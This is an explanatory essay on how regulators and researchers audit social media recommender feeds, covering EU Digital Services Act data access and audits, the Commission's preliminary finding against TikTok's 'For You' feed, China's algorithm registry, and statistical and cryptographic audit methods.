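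The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* (2025), which took effect on 29 October 2025. Its preamble gives examples of data that researchers can request, including records of what individual users saw and did, the data that a platform uses to personalise recommendations, and the results of A/B tests of new features. These are well suited to an audit of influence. Ranking weights and source code are not among the examples, but the list is not exhaustive, and a researcher could argue that weights are "data related to content recommendations".

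An application goes through several stages:

1. The researcher applies through an online portal, either to the regulator in their own country or to the one in the country where the platform is established. The second regulator always makes the decision.
2. It has 80 working days, or about 16 weeks, to approve or refuse, and can extend this if it gives reasons.
3. If it approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that sets the date and conditions of access, and publishes a summary.
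4. The platform can ask for changes on the ground that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information. If it dislikes the answer, it can propose mediation, which can take up to 65 more working days from the regulator's decision.
5. The platform then provides the data. For sensitive records, the regulator can require a secure environment, a computer system run by the platform or a third party, where researchers analyse the data but can't take it away.

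The European Commission states that commercial considerations should not automatically justify refusing researchers' requests for data, though they may justify tighter conditions. But the procedure applies only to data that a platform already holds, and researchers cannot use it to order a new experiment. For example, they cannot obtain results comparing a platform's ranking with a chronological feed if the company has never run that test.

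### The first year of applications

Catalina Goanta and Adriana Iamnitchi's team applied on the day the portal opened and received one of the first refusals. They wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams had promoted candidates on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) say they asked for public posts that TikTok's research interface failed to supply, and for private data on reported content, reshares outside the app and internal moderation guidelines. They did not ask for experiments or ranking weights.

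The Irish regulator turned down the three applicants on 19 February 2026 because they had failed five of the seven conditions. All three worked at Dutch universities, but they failed one condition because their proof of this was not in a language that the regulator accepts. More substantially, the regulator wanted a better account of data security, why the team needed each kind of data, and how the team would publish results without exposing users.

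Goanta and Iamnitchi largely accept the verdict. They had treated the application like a bid for research funding, but it was a legal procedure that needed university lawyers, security officers and data protection staff from the start. Even with a better application, they add, a contract that forbids them to share sensitive data would stop other scientists from checking the analysis and might make journals reluctant to publish it.

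Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports a conference talk on 16 September in which Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said regulators had still not approved any. Neither source gives the number of refusals.

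Much of the work falls on the Irish authority, because Ireland was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services in 2025, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). The Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit to the list in August 2026, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026).

Nobody outside the regulators can tell whether any applicant has asked for experiments, ranking weights or code. The European Commission says only that most applications concern social media and risks such as illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. Regulators publish a summary only when they send a request to a platform, so the public doesn't learn about pending or refused applications unless the researchers describe them. Researchers asked for access to A/B test data while the Commission was drafting the rules. A year after those rules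 took effect, no published study of a feed's influence uses data that a regulator obtained through such a request.

### The fine on X

The Commission has more firmly enforced the simpler duty to give researchers access to public data. Its first fine under the DSA, 120 million euros against X in December 2025, was partly for breaching this duty. It had reached a preliminary finding against X on this point in July 2024, and it reached similar ones against TikTok and Meta in October 2025, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025).

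On 16 July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan for meeting its transparency and data access duties and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). X has challenged the decision in court.

X has published much of its ranking code, but researchers also need large collections of public posts to find out which posts spread. X rejected about three quarters of applications for such collections, while TikTok approved about three quarters of those it received, according to a conference report on Snurblog. Even if X complied fully with the decision against it, nobody would gain access to its experiments, because they are not public data.

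### Access in the UK and the US

British researchers have had less help from the law. After gathering evidence for a year, a taskforce convened by Smart Data Research UK concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face barriers to the data they need to study subjects from children's well-being to national security. Its report proposes steps towards a more secure system of access, according to Latest Health News' *Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce final report* (2026).

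In the United States, Project Mercury became public through a lawsuit. Lawsuits are a poor substitute for a right of access, because lawyers look for documents that help prove their case and a court can seal the rest. American and British academics can also apply for data under Article 40, but only to study risks in the EU, so they could not use it to study how a feed affected voters in Ohio.

### When the company chooses the evidence

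All these routes leave researchers dependent on what a company decides to record and reveal. A company can mislead them without falsifying anything. Suppose a ranking raises users' anxiety by 0.10 SD, and a company honestly runs ten studies of it, each with a standard error of 0.10. The estimates will scatter around the true figure by chance. If the company releases only the five lowest, they will average about 0.03, less than a third of the real effect.

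To prevent this, researchers need to know about the studies a company did not release. The delegated act requires each platform to publish a catalogue of the data that researchers can request, which could reveal these studies if it listed every experiment. But the catalogues don't have to be complete, and Bruns reports that those published so far are highly superficial. Researchers can legally request data that a catalogue omits, but in practice they must describe the data and explain why they need it, which is difficult for an experiment they have never heard of. GESIS plans a public monitor of the catalogues, which should at least make the gaps easier to see.

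Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, notes that neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data", and argues that platforms exploit this by treating it as predefined sets of anonymous totals. Such totals would be enough to report an experiment's average effect, but they would not let a researcher check whether more people had dropped out of one group than another, or whether a small share of users had reacted strongly.

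Most of the rules for secure environments protect users' data from researchers. The operator must control who enters, limit them to the approved data and log what they do. Fewer rules protect researchers from incomplete data, but platforms must supply codebooks and changelogs, which explain what each entry means and what has changed over time, and they can't forbid standard analysis tools. A regulator can also consult experts with no ties to either side.

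Researchers can check some of a platform's data by having volunteers record their own feeds. If the platform's file for the same people lacks some of the recorded posts, the file is incomplete. Researchers can't check an experiment this way, because users don't know which test group they are in. For experiments, a changelog with dated ranking changes matters more. With one, readers of Meta's 2020 election studies would have known that the control group's feed had changed partway through.

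## What do legally required audits check?

Under the DSA, very large platforms must assess the risks of their recommender systems and pay an outside firm to audit them every year. They must publish the reports, except for confidential passages, so the public gets some evidence without applying for data. Five articles of the law matter most for recommenders.

| Article | Duty | Evidence that would show compliance |
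|---|---|---|
| 27 | Explain the main parameters of recommender systems in plain language, and let users easily switch between any options on offer | The published text, the controls, and a feed that responds to them |
| 38 | Offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling | A feed that does not depend on the user's traits or past behaviour |
| 34 | Assess systemic risks every year, including those that the design of recommender systems creates | An analysis of what users are shown and what harm could follow |
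| 35 | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks | A measured fall in the risk |
| 37 | Pay for a yearly independent audit | An auditor's conclusion on each duty |

Article 27 applies to all but the smallest platforms, while the other four articles apply only to very large platforms and search engines. Profiling means using personal data automatically to predict things such as a person's interests or behaviour.

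Article 27 requires only a general description of the model. A platform must name its most significant criteria and give reasons for their relative importance, but it need not publish ranking weights. Chapman (2025), in the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, compared the first audits of six services and found that several companies had defined the law's key terms themselves. TikTok told its auditor that main parameters were "broad categories of signals", such as information about the user. Pinterest stayed close to the law's wording, while Google and X offered no definition. TikTok also defined "easily accessible", but the published report redacts the definition, so readers can't tell what standard the auditor applied.

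In the earlier example of posts A and B, cutting the reply weight from 20 to 5 reversed their order. A platform that describes replies only as a type of "interaction" could make that change without revising its public explanation.

### How auditors tested user controls

Three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did most of the early audits. The first round followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking things other than past financial accounts. Under it, auditors can inspect records, watch a procedure, question managers, seek confirmation from third parties, or repeat a procedure themselves. The European Commission's rules for DSA audits also require evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable, but they don't define how much is sufficient.

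In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) examined four reports from that first round, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. The auditors all checked whether users could choose how the system makes recommendations, but they did so in different ways.

| Service | Auditor | Check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | EY | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | How much the recommendations changed |
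| Facebook and Instagram | EY | Confirmed that the option existed and was easy to reach | Whether it changed the feed |
| TikTok | KPMG | Examined the options but could not get enough evidence about every change to the system | Whether the options worked throughout the period |

EY applied different tests to Facebook and YouTube for the same legal duty. The test it described for YouTube would catch a button that does nothing, but the one it described for Facebook would not. Chapman warned that an audit's value depends on which firm carries it out, but here the tests differed within a single firm.

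Chapman considers the YouTube check the most robust of the six, but EY did not report how much the recommendations change when the user changes nothing. The check needs that comparison because feeds change whenever someone reloads them. For example, two successive loads might have 12 of 20 videos in common, on average, if the user changes nothing, and 11 if the user changes an option between them. Nine videos would then differ after the user changed the option, but the option would be responsible for only about one of them.

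According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, KPMG determined that TikTok's options did alter the recommendations, but Solarova and colleagues quote the firm as unable to determine this for the "entire Evaluation Period". Both statements can be true, because a control that works on the day of the test may not have worked three months earlier. A recommender may retrain continuously, unlike an accounting procedure, which usually stays the same until someone decides to change it.

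Solarova and colleagues noticed that auditors who admitted such gaps tended to reach negative conclusions, while those who made vaguer claims reached positive ones. YouTube's auditors, for example, reached a positive conclusion after reporting that the platform sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", without giving figures. Four reports by two firms are too few to establish a general pattern, and the researchers did not see the confidential annexes, which may contain the missing figures. Still, auditors who expect that admitting gaps will hurt a client have a reason to write less about what their tests could not show.

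Platforms also choose their own auditors. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, cut back its planned testing of X's recommender disclosures because the experts it needed were unavailable. It still gave X negative opinions on risk assessment and mitigation, according to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). X then hired a different auditor, while the other platforms kept theirs. The timing doesn't prove that X replaced FTI because of its criticism, but other auditors will have noticed the change.

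FTI reached those opinions while the Commission was investigating X on the same points. KPMG, by contrast, gave no opinion on TikTok's general duty to protect minors because a Commission investigation was under way. If most firms do as KPMG did, audit reports will contain the least information about the problems that regulators consider serious enough to investigate.

### The 2026 reports

The third round of audits also covers platforms' commitments under the EU's code of conduct on disinformation, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the 2026 reports published by 1 December, when others were still unpublished. It traces age checks, generative AI, scams, and the Commission's guidelines on minors through the filings of 12 services, but not controls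 over recommendations.

Some of the many numbers in the new reports are hard to interpret. For example, TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but did not make clear whether that was most of the AI-generated videos on the platform or a small fraction. Scott and Jahangir caution that the documents do not establish whether companies are keeping users safe.

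Auditors can reject a platform's reasoning as well as check its documents. FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year running, and rejected the company's argument that site-wide age checks would push people towards less safe sites.

### Auditing a possible harm

An auditor can start from the wording of Article 27, look for a control and try it, or start from a possible harm, which means they must decide what would count as evidence of it. Anna-Katharina Meßmer and Martin Degeling, then at the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, proposed the second approach in 2023. Their risk-scenario method has four steps: planning the audit, defining scenarios, developing measurements and evaluating the results. It also includes consulting the groups that the risk affects.

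For videos about body image, the auditor would plan by choosing the service (TikTok's For You feed), the risk (harm to minors' mental health) and the people to consult, such as teenagers, clinicians and the engineers who run the feed. They would also find out what the platform already records.

The scenario should be specific enough that it could be proven false. For example, a 15-year-old watches several weight-loss videos to the end, and over the next month her feed shows her so many similar ones that she becomes less satisfied with her body. The feed could show her that many videos without changing how she feels about her body, so exposure and influence need to be measured separately.

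| | Exposure | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Body-image videos as a share of all videos shown in the next month, and the longest unbroken run of them | Score on a body-satisfaction questionnaire after a month |
| Comparison | Similar teenagers without the platform's safeguard, and teenagers who had not watched such videos | Similar teenagers whom the platform randomly assigns to a feed with less repetition |
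| Evidence needed | Logs of what the platform showed, with a sample of videos that experts have labelled | A field experiment with surveys before and after |

The exposure claim needs two comparisons because they can support opposite conclusions. Suppose body-image videos make up 3 per cent of the feed for teenagers who had not watched any. For those who had, the share is 24 per cent without the safeguard and 17 per cent with it. The platform could correctly report that its safeguard cuts the share by 29 per cent, and a critic could correctly reply that the share is still nearly six times that of other teenagers. The auditor should therefore decide before seeing the data what level of exposure would be acceptable.

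Test accounts could supply some of the exposure evidence, but they can't measure effects on body satisfaction. To test the influence claim, the platform could recruit teenagers who have already watched several body-image videos and randomly give half of them a feed with stricter limits on repetition. Nobody would see more of the videos than usual. The platform would have to choose participants by what they watched before the experiment. If it instead compared the heaviest viewers during the experiment, those with the stricter feed would be only the most determined viewers, and the two groups would no longer be alike.

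Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations would take about 6,280 teenagers in each group, by the formula given earlier. TikTok could easily find that many, though it would need their consent and probably their parents'.

Finally, the auditor compares the results with the limits set beforehand. If the stricter feed halves exposure but body satisfaction doesn't change, the measure works as designed but may not reduce the harm. The auditor should also name in advance any group the feed might affect more strongly, such as teenagers with a history of eating disorders, and recruit enough members to study them separately.

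Solarova and colleagues object that the method still relies on conventional techniques such as code review, document analysis and interface testing. They prefer to simulate users and analyse how the system responds. That would strengthen only the exposure half of this audit. The method's main strength is that it makes auditors notice when they can't answer the question with the available techniques.

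### The Commission's finding on TikTok

Regulators have since examined a very similar scenario. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the DSA over the "rabbit hole effect". The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes how the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even if the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials told journalists this was, to their knowledge, the first enforcement action of its kind anywhere.

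Article 34 requires TikTok to assess how its algorithm may lead users into rabbit holes, and the Commission found that it did not do so adequately. The Commission also found that TikTok's safeguards are not "proportionate, reasonable and effective", the test in Article 35.

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk report, in which the company acknowledges that repeatedly viewing what it calls "Concentrated Content" may harm well-being even if every video is within the rules. But TikTok combined this risk with others, such as dangerous challenges and extended use, and gave them all a single rating of medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. The report contains little about what the feed shows people after a first video, such as how often similar videos follow or whether they become more extreme.

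Isola also found that the evidence TikTok cited for the lower rating did not match its main safeguard. That safeguard, which TikTok calls dispersion, spaces out similar videos that the platform allows. But TikTok cited the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Removal counts do not measure how often someone sees several permitted videos on the same theme.

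According to the Commission, dispersion does not reduce repetition enough, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and the "not interested" button stops working after a while. Results from Kaplan and colleagues' test accounts partly support this. After the accounts stopped pressing the button, many of their feeds filled with an unwanted topic again.

The Commission wants TikTok to change the design of the feed. According to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the Commission's examples are relying more on preferences that users state, no longer using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, making the controls easier to find and use, and testing the algorithm regularly.

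TikTok rejected the Commission's statements as "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control", according to *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026). The finding is not final. TikTok can inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission must consult the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators. If the Commission then confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

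### Why the finding is not proof of harm

The Commission's case against TikTok makes claims that need different kinds of proof. Investigators can use TikTok's report and internal documents to show that it assessed the risk badly. To show that the safeguards fail, they need to measure exposure, for example by counting how many similar videos appear after someone presses "not interested". Neither claim requires proof that the feed made anyone's mental health worse.

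The case also rests on a third claim, that long runs of such videos can harm people. But Article 34 covers "foreseeable" negative effects as well as actual ones, so the Commission has to show only a credible risk of harm, rather than measured injury. It took the same approach in February, when it preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how features such as infinite scroll and autoplay could harm users (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026).

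The evidence officials have described fits this reading. They obtained TikTok's internal documents and data, and psychologists, psychiatrists and system designers helped them study some 20,000 videos. They deliberately looked at videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. One official told reporters that the tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". That is plausible for a claim about exposure, since investigators can observe which videos appear in the feed without knowing how they were selected. Experts can also judge whether a run of videos looks dangerous, but their judgement doesn't measure how viewers would have felt with a different feed. The officials keep their test methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for the tests, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the results.

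It makes sense to treat inadequate assessment as an offence in itself because TikTok has the logs and can run the experiments. If the Commission had to prove an effect on users before it could act, a company could protect itself by never measuring one.

A final decision against TikTok would not establish whether its ranking causes harm, or how much. A court hearing a claim for damages would still have to decide whether the feed had injured a particular person. The decision also would not show that the proposed changes would help. A teenager who is anxious about her weight might ask for more dieting videos, and a feed that relied more on stated preferences would supply them. The request for regular testing may therefore be the most valuable, provided that TikTok tests new designs on randomly assigned users and measures more than engagement.

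TikTok may already have relevant data. Martin describes an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg, which found that the company had made design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects but had withheld them from a control group of about 10 per cent of its users. If TikTok assigned that group at random, comparing it with everyone else would show how much the changes reduced repetition. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after the app had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. A single case cannot establish whether the changes would have protected him, but it shows the ethical problem with withholding a safeguard to measure its effect. An experiment that adds protection for some users, like the one sketched above, is easier to justify.

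The Commission has also used the case to support the KIDS Act, a law it proposed in September 2026. The act would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement to recommend content to children. A regulator could check compliance with much of that rule by inspecting the ranking model, without measuring the recommendations' influence on users.

### China's algorithm registry

China relies more on disclosure to the state. Rules issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other government bodies took effect in March 2022. They require providers of recommender systems that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to register within ten working days of launching the service. The provider must state the algorithm's type and purpose, and submit an assessment of its own security risks and a summary for publication.

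The first public list, in August 2022, contained 30 algorithms, including those of the shopping site Taobao and of Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app. Each entry gave a short, general description of how the system worked. The rules also require providers to let users turn off recommendations based on their personal characteristics, much as Article 38 does. But providers must also promote "mainstream values", so the state may want to know about a system's influence partly in order to direct it.

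A Chinese provider's self-assessment resembles the risk assessment that Article 34 requires, but the provider sends it to the regulator and the public sees only the summary. Outsiders therefore can't compare the company's rating of a risk with the evidence it gave for that rating, as Isola did with TikTok's European report.

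## Can an audit test a fixed standard without seeing inside?

The European audits leave each firm to decide what evidence would show that a control or safeguard works. Some computer scientists think regulators should instead write rules about a recommender's outputs that are precise enough to test statistically. An auditor would then need only black-box access, meaning the ability to choose inputs, run the system on them and record the resulting feeds, so the company could keep its code and weights secret.

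### A rule about pairs of users

Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, designed a test for rules that require the system to behave similarly for two given inputs. For example, a regulator could require that two people who differ only in political leaning see similar medical advice about Covid-19. The auditor can invent both people, so the test doesn't need anyone's personal data.

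Cen and Shah define "similarly" by what readers would decide. In their hypothetical, two identical people read different feeds and then face the same choices, such as whether to get vaccinated. The system complies if nobody could confidently tell from those choices that the system had received different inputs. The auditor doesn't have to observe the choices, because in this model the inputs affect them only through the feed, so the choices can't contain more information about the inputs than the feed does. If the best possible test can't tell the feeds apart, no test of the choices could do better.

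The auditor needs a list of input pairs, a numerical description of each post, a family of statistical models that could have produced the feeds, and a maximum false-alarm rate, ε. The test treats the m posts in each feed as independent draws from a distribution with r unknown parameters. It estimates those parameters from each feed, as θ̂ and θ̂′, and fails the system if:

(θ̂ − θ̂′)ᵀ I(θ̂) (θ̂ − θ̂′) ≥ (2/m) χ²ᵣ(1 − ε)

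I is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the parameters can be estimated from each post. The last term is the value that a chi-squared variable with r degrees of freedom exceeds with probability ε. If both feeds come from the same distribution, the chance of a false alarm is at most ε once the feeds are long enough. For short feeds, this bound is only approximate.

### A worked test

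Suppose each post about Covid-19 either recommends vaccination or doesn't. The only parameter is the share that recommend it, p, and the Fisher information is 1/(p(1 − p)). In the left-leaning profile's feed, 60 out of 100 posts about Covid-19 recommend vaccination, compared with 45 out of 100 in the right-leaning profile's feed.

The left side of the formula is 0.15² ÷ (0.60 × 0.40), or 0.094. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the limit is 2 × 3.84 ÷ 100, or 0.077, so the system fails. At 1 per cent, the limit rises to 0.133 and the same feeds pass.

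The table gives the smallest gap that fails when the first profile's share is 60 per cent.

| Posts in each feed | 5% false-alarm rate | 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25 points | 33 points |
| 100 | 14 points | 18 points |
| 1,000 | 4 points | 6 points |

The false-alarm rate limits how often the test wrongly accuses the platform, but it doesn't limit how often the test misses a real difference. If the system's true shares were 60 and 50 per cent, a test of 100 posts with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would miss the difference about 70 per cent of the time.

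The result depends just as much on the length of the feed. Shares of 60 and 45 per cent pass in a session of 30 posts but fail if the auditor pools four sessions. With 100,000 posts, a gap of half a percentage point would fail. The test therefore measures whether a difference is detectable, and a regulator who cares about the size of the difference has to set a separate limit.

Testing many pairs also makes a chance failure more likely. A fair system that faces 100 independent tests, each with a 5 per cent false-positive rate, will almost certainly fail at least one. The auditor can set a much lower false-positive rate for each pair or, as Cen and Shah suggest, allow some share of pairs to fail.

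### The most gullible reader

The test also relies on an assumption about readers. Cen and Shah prove that, under certain conditions, the decisions that depend most on the feed are those of a hypothetical "most gullible user", whose conclusions exactly match the best unbiased estimate. In their example, one feed gives accurate weather forecasts and another exaggerates the chance of rain. The gullible reader takes an umbrella only after reading the exaggerated forecasts, while someone who always expects rain takes one either way. If switching between two feeds wouldn't change the gullible reader's decisions, it shouldn't change anyone else's.

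This reader gives every post equal weight regardless of position, although choosing positions is most of what a recommender does. The reader also learns only what the auditor measures. In the vaccination example, two feeds with equal shares would pass even if the remaining posts were about clinic opening hours in one feed and were frightening stories about side effects in the other.

Huleihel and Refael (2022) object in *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* that Cen and Shah's gullible reader may be unrealistic, which would cause too many false alarms, and that the standard leaves people no room to change their minds gradually. They also worry that fake accounts could pose as even more gullible users. This last worry seems mistaken, because the gullible reader is a mathematical construct that no account can alter.

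Their alternative averages the estimated influence over many users and follows their feeds over time. It also uses two limits, a lower one for an acceptable difference and a higher one for a violation, so the regulator can state how large a difference matters. Cen and Shah avoided averages because they can hide bad results for a minority.

### The cost to the platform

Cen and Shah define the cost of a rule as the difference between the best result the platform could get from any feed and the best it could get from a feed that passes the audit. The result can be revenue, engagement or anything else the platform wants to maximise. They prove that the cost can be zero if the result does not depend on some feature of the feed that the platform can vary to make feeds harder to tell apart.

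Suppose each post has a score for political slant, and revenue depends on a feed's average slant but not on how widely the posts vary. With 30 posts and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, two feeds can pass the audit if their averages differ by up to about half a standard deviation. The platform can double the permitted gap by mixing in more varied posts until the standard deviation of the scores doubles.

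Cen and Shah welcome this as an incentive to show people more diverse posts. But a platform could exploit it by putting the varied posts at the bottom of the feed, where few people look, while still slanting two groups' feeds in opposite directions. The theorem proves only that it is possible for a platform to comply without losing anything. Cen and Shah ran no experiments, and a platform whose users engaged less with varied feeds would lose something.

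### Comparing a feed with what the user agreed to

Comparing two users' feeds can't detect a slant that the platform gives to everyone. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (Cen, Mądry and Shah, 2023) instead compares each user's feed with a baseline feed of content the user has agreed to see.

One version of the audit divides the available posts into two pools. The baseline pool contains posts from friends, followed accounts and subscribed pages, while the injected pool contains advertisements and suggestions. The default baseline algorithm picks posts at random from the baseline pool, though a chronological feed could also serve. The platform lets the auditor run both the platform's algorithm and the baseline for a set of invented users. The auditor then applies almost the same test as before. The platform may inject posts as long as the two feeds remain hard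 to tell apart.

Cen and colleagues ran a simulation in which each post was a single number, such as an estimate of the day's temperature. The baseline posts had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, each feed had 30 posts, and the false-alarm rate was 1 per cent. They generated 1,000 filtered feeds for each of many combinations of average and spread. Feeds further from the baseline failed more often, but slightly more varied feeds could have averages further from the baseline's and still pass.

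By their formula, if both feeds have a standard deviation of 1, the averages can differ by up to 0.78, which is a generous allowance. If the temperature estimates in the baseline feed had a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the platform could show estimates about 1.5 degrees warmer on average and still pass the audit.

The recommender can also change the baseline. In the X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, people who switched the algorithm on later followed more conservative activists. Posts by those activists would then count as content the users had agreed to, and an audit comparing the users' feeds with the new baseline would miss the change.

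### Testing what a user could have changed

A narrow feed may reflect a narrow recommender or a user with narrow tastes. Akpinar, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, give the example of an Instagram user who watches only dog videos even when the app suggests others. They write a recommendation as A(D, τ), where A is the algorithm, D is the training data and τ is the user's own record. To learn about A, an auditor has to change D or τ and see how the recommendations respond.

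They use this approach to define two measures:

reachability of item k = max P(the system recommends k), over all versions of τ with at most B changed entries

stability = max distance between A(D, τ) and A(D′, τ), over all D′ that differ from D for at most B other users

Reachability, which the researchers take from earlier work by Dean and colleagues, measures what a user could have obtained by behaving differently. Suppose a nurse who wants to become a programmer has a 1 per cent chance of seeing a programming job. If changing five entries in her record could raise that chance to 40 per cent, the job's reachability is 0.40. If no five changes could raise her chance above 1 per cent, she has almost no control over whether she sees the job. Unlike a counterfactual explanation, which identifies a change that would remove an item, reachability concerns changes that would bring one in.

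The stability measure shows how much other people's behaviour can change a user's recommendations, so a large value means an unstable system. A small group could manipulate such a system by interacting heavily with the posts it wanted others to see. But some instability is desirable, such as when a few hundred people start sharing news of a flood. Akpinar and colleagues acknowledge that the measure doesn't show whether the promoted content is good or bad.

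Akpinar and colleagues describe the access they need as black-box, but the auditor must be able to replace training data and retrain the system, which goes far beyond what a test account allows. The search is also enormous, since someone with 100 ratings on a five-point scale could change exactly five of them in about 77 billion ways. For some simple recommenders, researchers can calculate reachability without trying every combination. For a large neural network, an auditor would probably have to settle for the average over a random sample of changes, a variant that Akpinar and colleagues also suggest.

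### Passing only while under test

All these methods assume that the algorithm the auditor queries is the one that ranks real feeds. A platform might recognise an audit because the invented users have no friends or the queries arrive through a special interface, and respond with a milder ranking. Huleihel and Refael point out that one-off tests let an uncooperative platform comply only on the day of the test.

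Cen and colleagues note that a platform can run the test itself beforehand and make sure it passes for a given list of inputs. Even an honest company could produce misleading results this way, because auditors learn little about other users if engineers have adjusted the system to pass for a known list.

Auditors can reduce these risks by keeping the inputs secret, testing at random times and making invented users resemble real ones. They can also compare the audit's results with feeds recorded by volunteers. If the platform can't identify the volunteers, it can't give them a special ranking without giving it to ordinary users too.

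### Proving which model ran

Another safeguard is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets someone show that a calculation was correct without revealing the private numbers in it. Kang (2023) proposed in *Empowering Users to Verify Twitter's Algorithmic Integrity with zkml* that Twitter use such proofs for its ranking model. The company would first publish a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties it to one set of learned parameters without disclosing them. It would then attach a proof to a ranking, and anyone could check that the committed model had produced the scores.

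Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, extended the idea to training. In their system, ZKAudit, the company commits to both its data and its model and proves that it trained the model on that data. An auditor can then submit any test as a program, and the company returns the answer with a proof that it ran the program honestly.

They tried this on a small recommender trained on 900,188 film ratings. One audit checked whether the system was suppressing an item by estimating where it ranked among all items. Placing the item within 5 percentage points cost $0.42, and placing it within 1 point cost $10.59. A counterfactual audit, which required training the model twice, cost $8,456. Akpinar and colleagues' measures need this kind of retraining, and the auditor would never see the data.

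Checking a proof takes milliseconds, but producing one is slow. In *zkComposer*, Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) measured an existing system on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Running the model on 64 tokens, or pieces of text, took 0.095 seconds, and producing the proof took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long. They made proving up to 6.84 times faster by splitting the proof into parts that computers can work on at the same time. According to *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the time to prove one GPT-2 token fell from 3,600 seconds to 1.5 seconds in three years.

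Some small services already use the technique. The company Giza, for example, attaches proofs to a news site's recommendations, and readers' browsers can check them. For the largest models, *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that the method still needs research and development, and finds that none of the four vendors it studied offers it. That may change with a newer result described in noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. The company Attestable gives early figures of 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion parameters, but by 12 August 2026 it had released nothing that would let outsiders check them.

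If proving one post's score takes 1.5 seconds, proving a single refresh of a feed with 2,000 candidate posts would take 50 minutes. But an auditor could check a random sample of rankings if the platform commits to every ranking before it learns which ones the auditor will check. If the platform used a different model for 1 per cent of rankings, 300 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of catching it.

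Secure hardware takes less computation than cryptographic proofs. A special chip signs a statement of which software it ran, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes for grant applications. The auditor then has to trust the chip and its maker. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) argues that with cryptographic proofs, the auditor relies on sound cryptography and on the link between the commitment and the real system, instead of on the company's honesty. If a company proves only its ranking model, it can still change the feed afterwards with filters or advertisements. It could also run the right model on a false record of the user's history.

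A valid proof does not show that a model is good for users. A company could commit to a model that favours whatever makes people angriest and still prove that the model produced every ranking.

### Who chooses the standard?

With any of these methods, someone still has to set the standard by choosing the pairs of users, the features of posts, the baseline, the permitted difference and the harm that the rule should prevent. These choices can decide the result. In Prama and colleagues' audit of X before the German election, the finding for the BSW party depended on the baseline. If a test compared the BSW's share of 1,000 appearances by politicians in the algorithmic feed with its share of 1,000 in the baseline, at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, X would fail with a baseline that reflected how much each party posted and pass with one that gave every followed account equal space.

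Cen and Shah answer that writing a rule and enforcing it are separate tasks, and that they address only enforcement. They argue that without a general procedure, auditors would have to invent a new test for each problem after it arose. This is a fair defence, but they acknowledge that a platform could describe posts by features that make the rule useless, and they rely on a "good-faith effort" to prevent this. A regulator would do better to choose the features itself and try several sets.

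Cen and colleagues would let users choose their own baselines. They argue that a national standard for acceptable content would merely transfer power from companies to lawmakers, and would probably conflict with free-speech protections in the United States. But someone must still decide what counts as a user's agreement. Following a friend's account ten years ago is weak evidence that a person wants all of that friend's political posts today. A user's choice may also be harmful. Cen and colleagues give the example of a user who enjoys conspiracy theories, whose baseline would contain them. They recommend other regulations alongside theirs.

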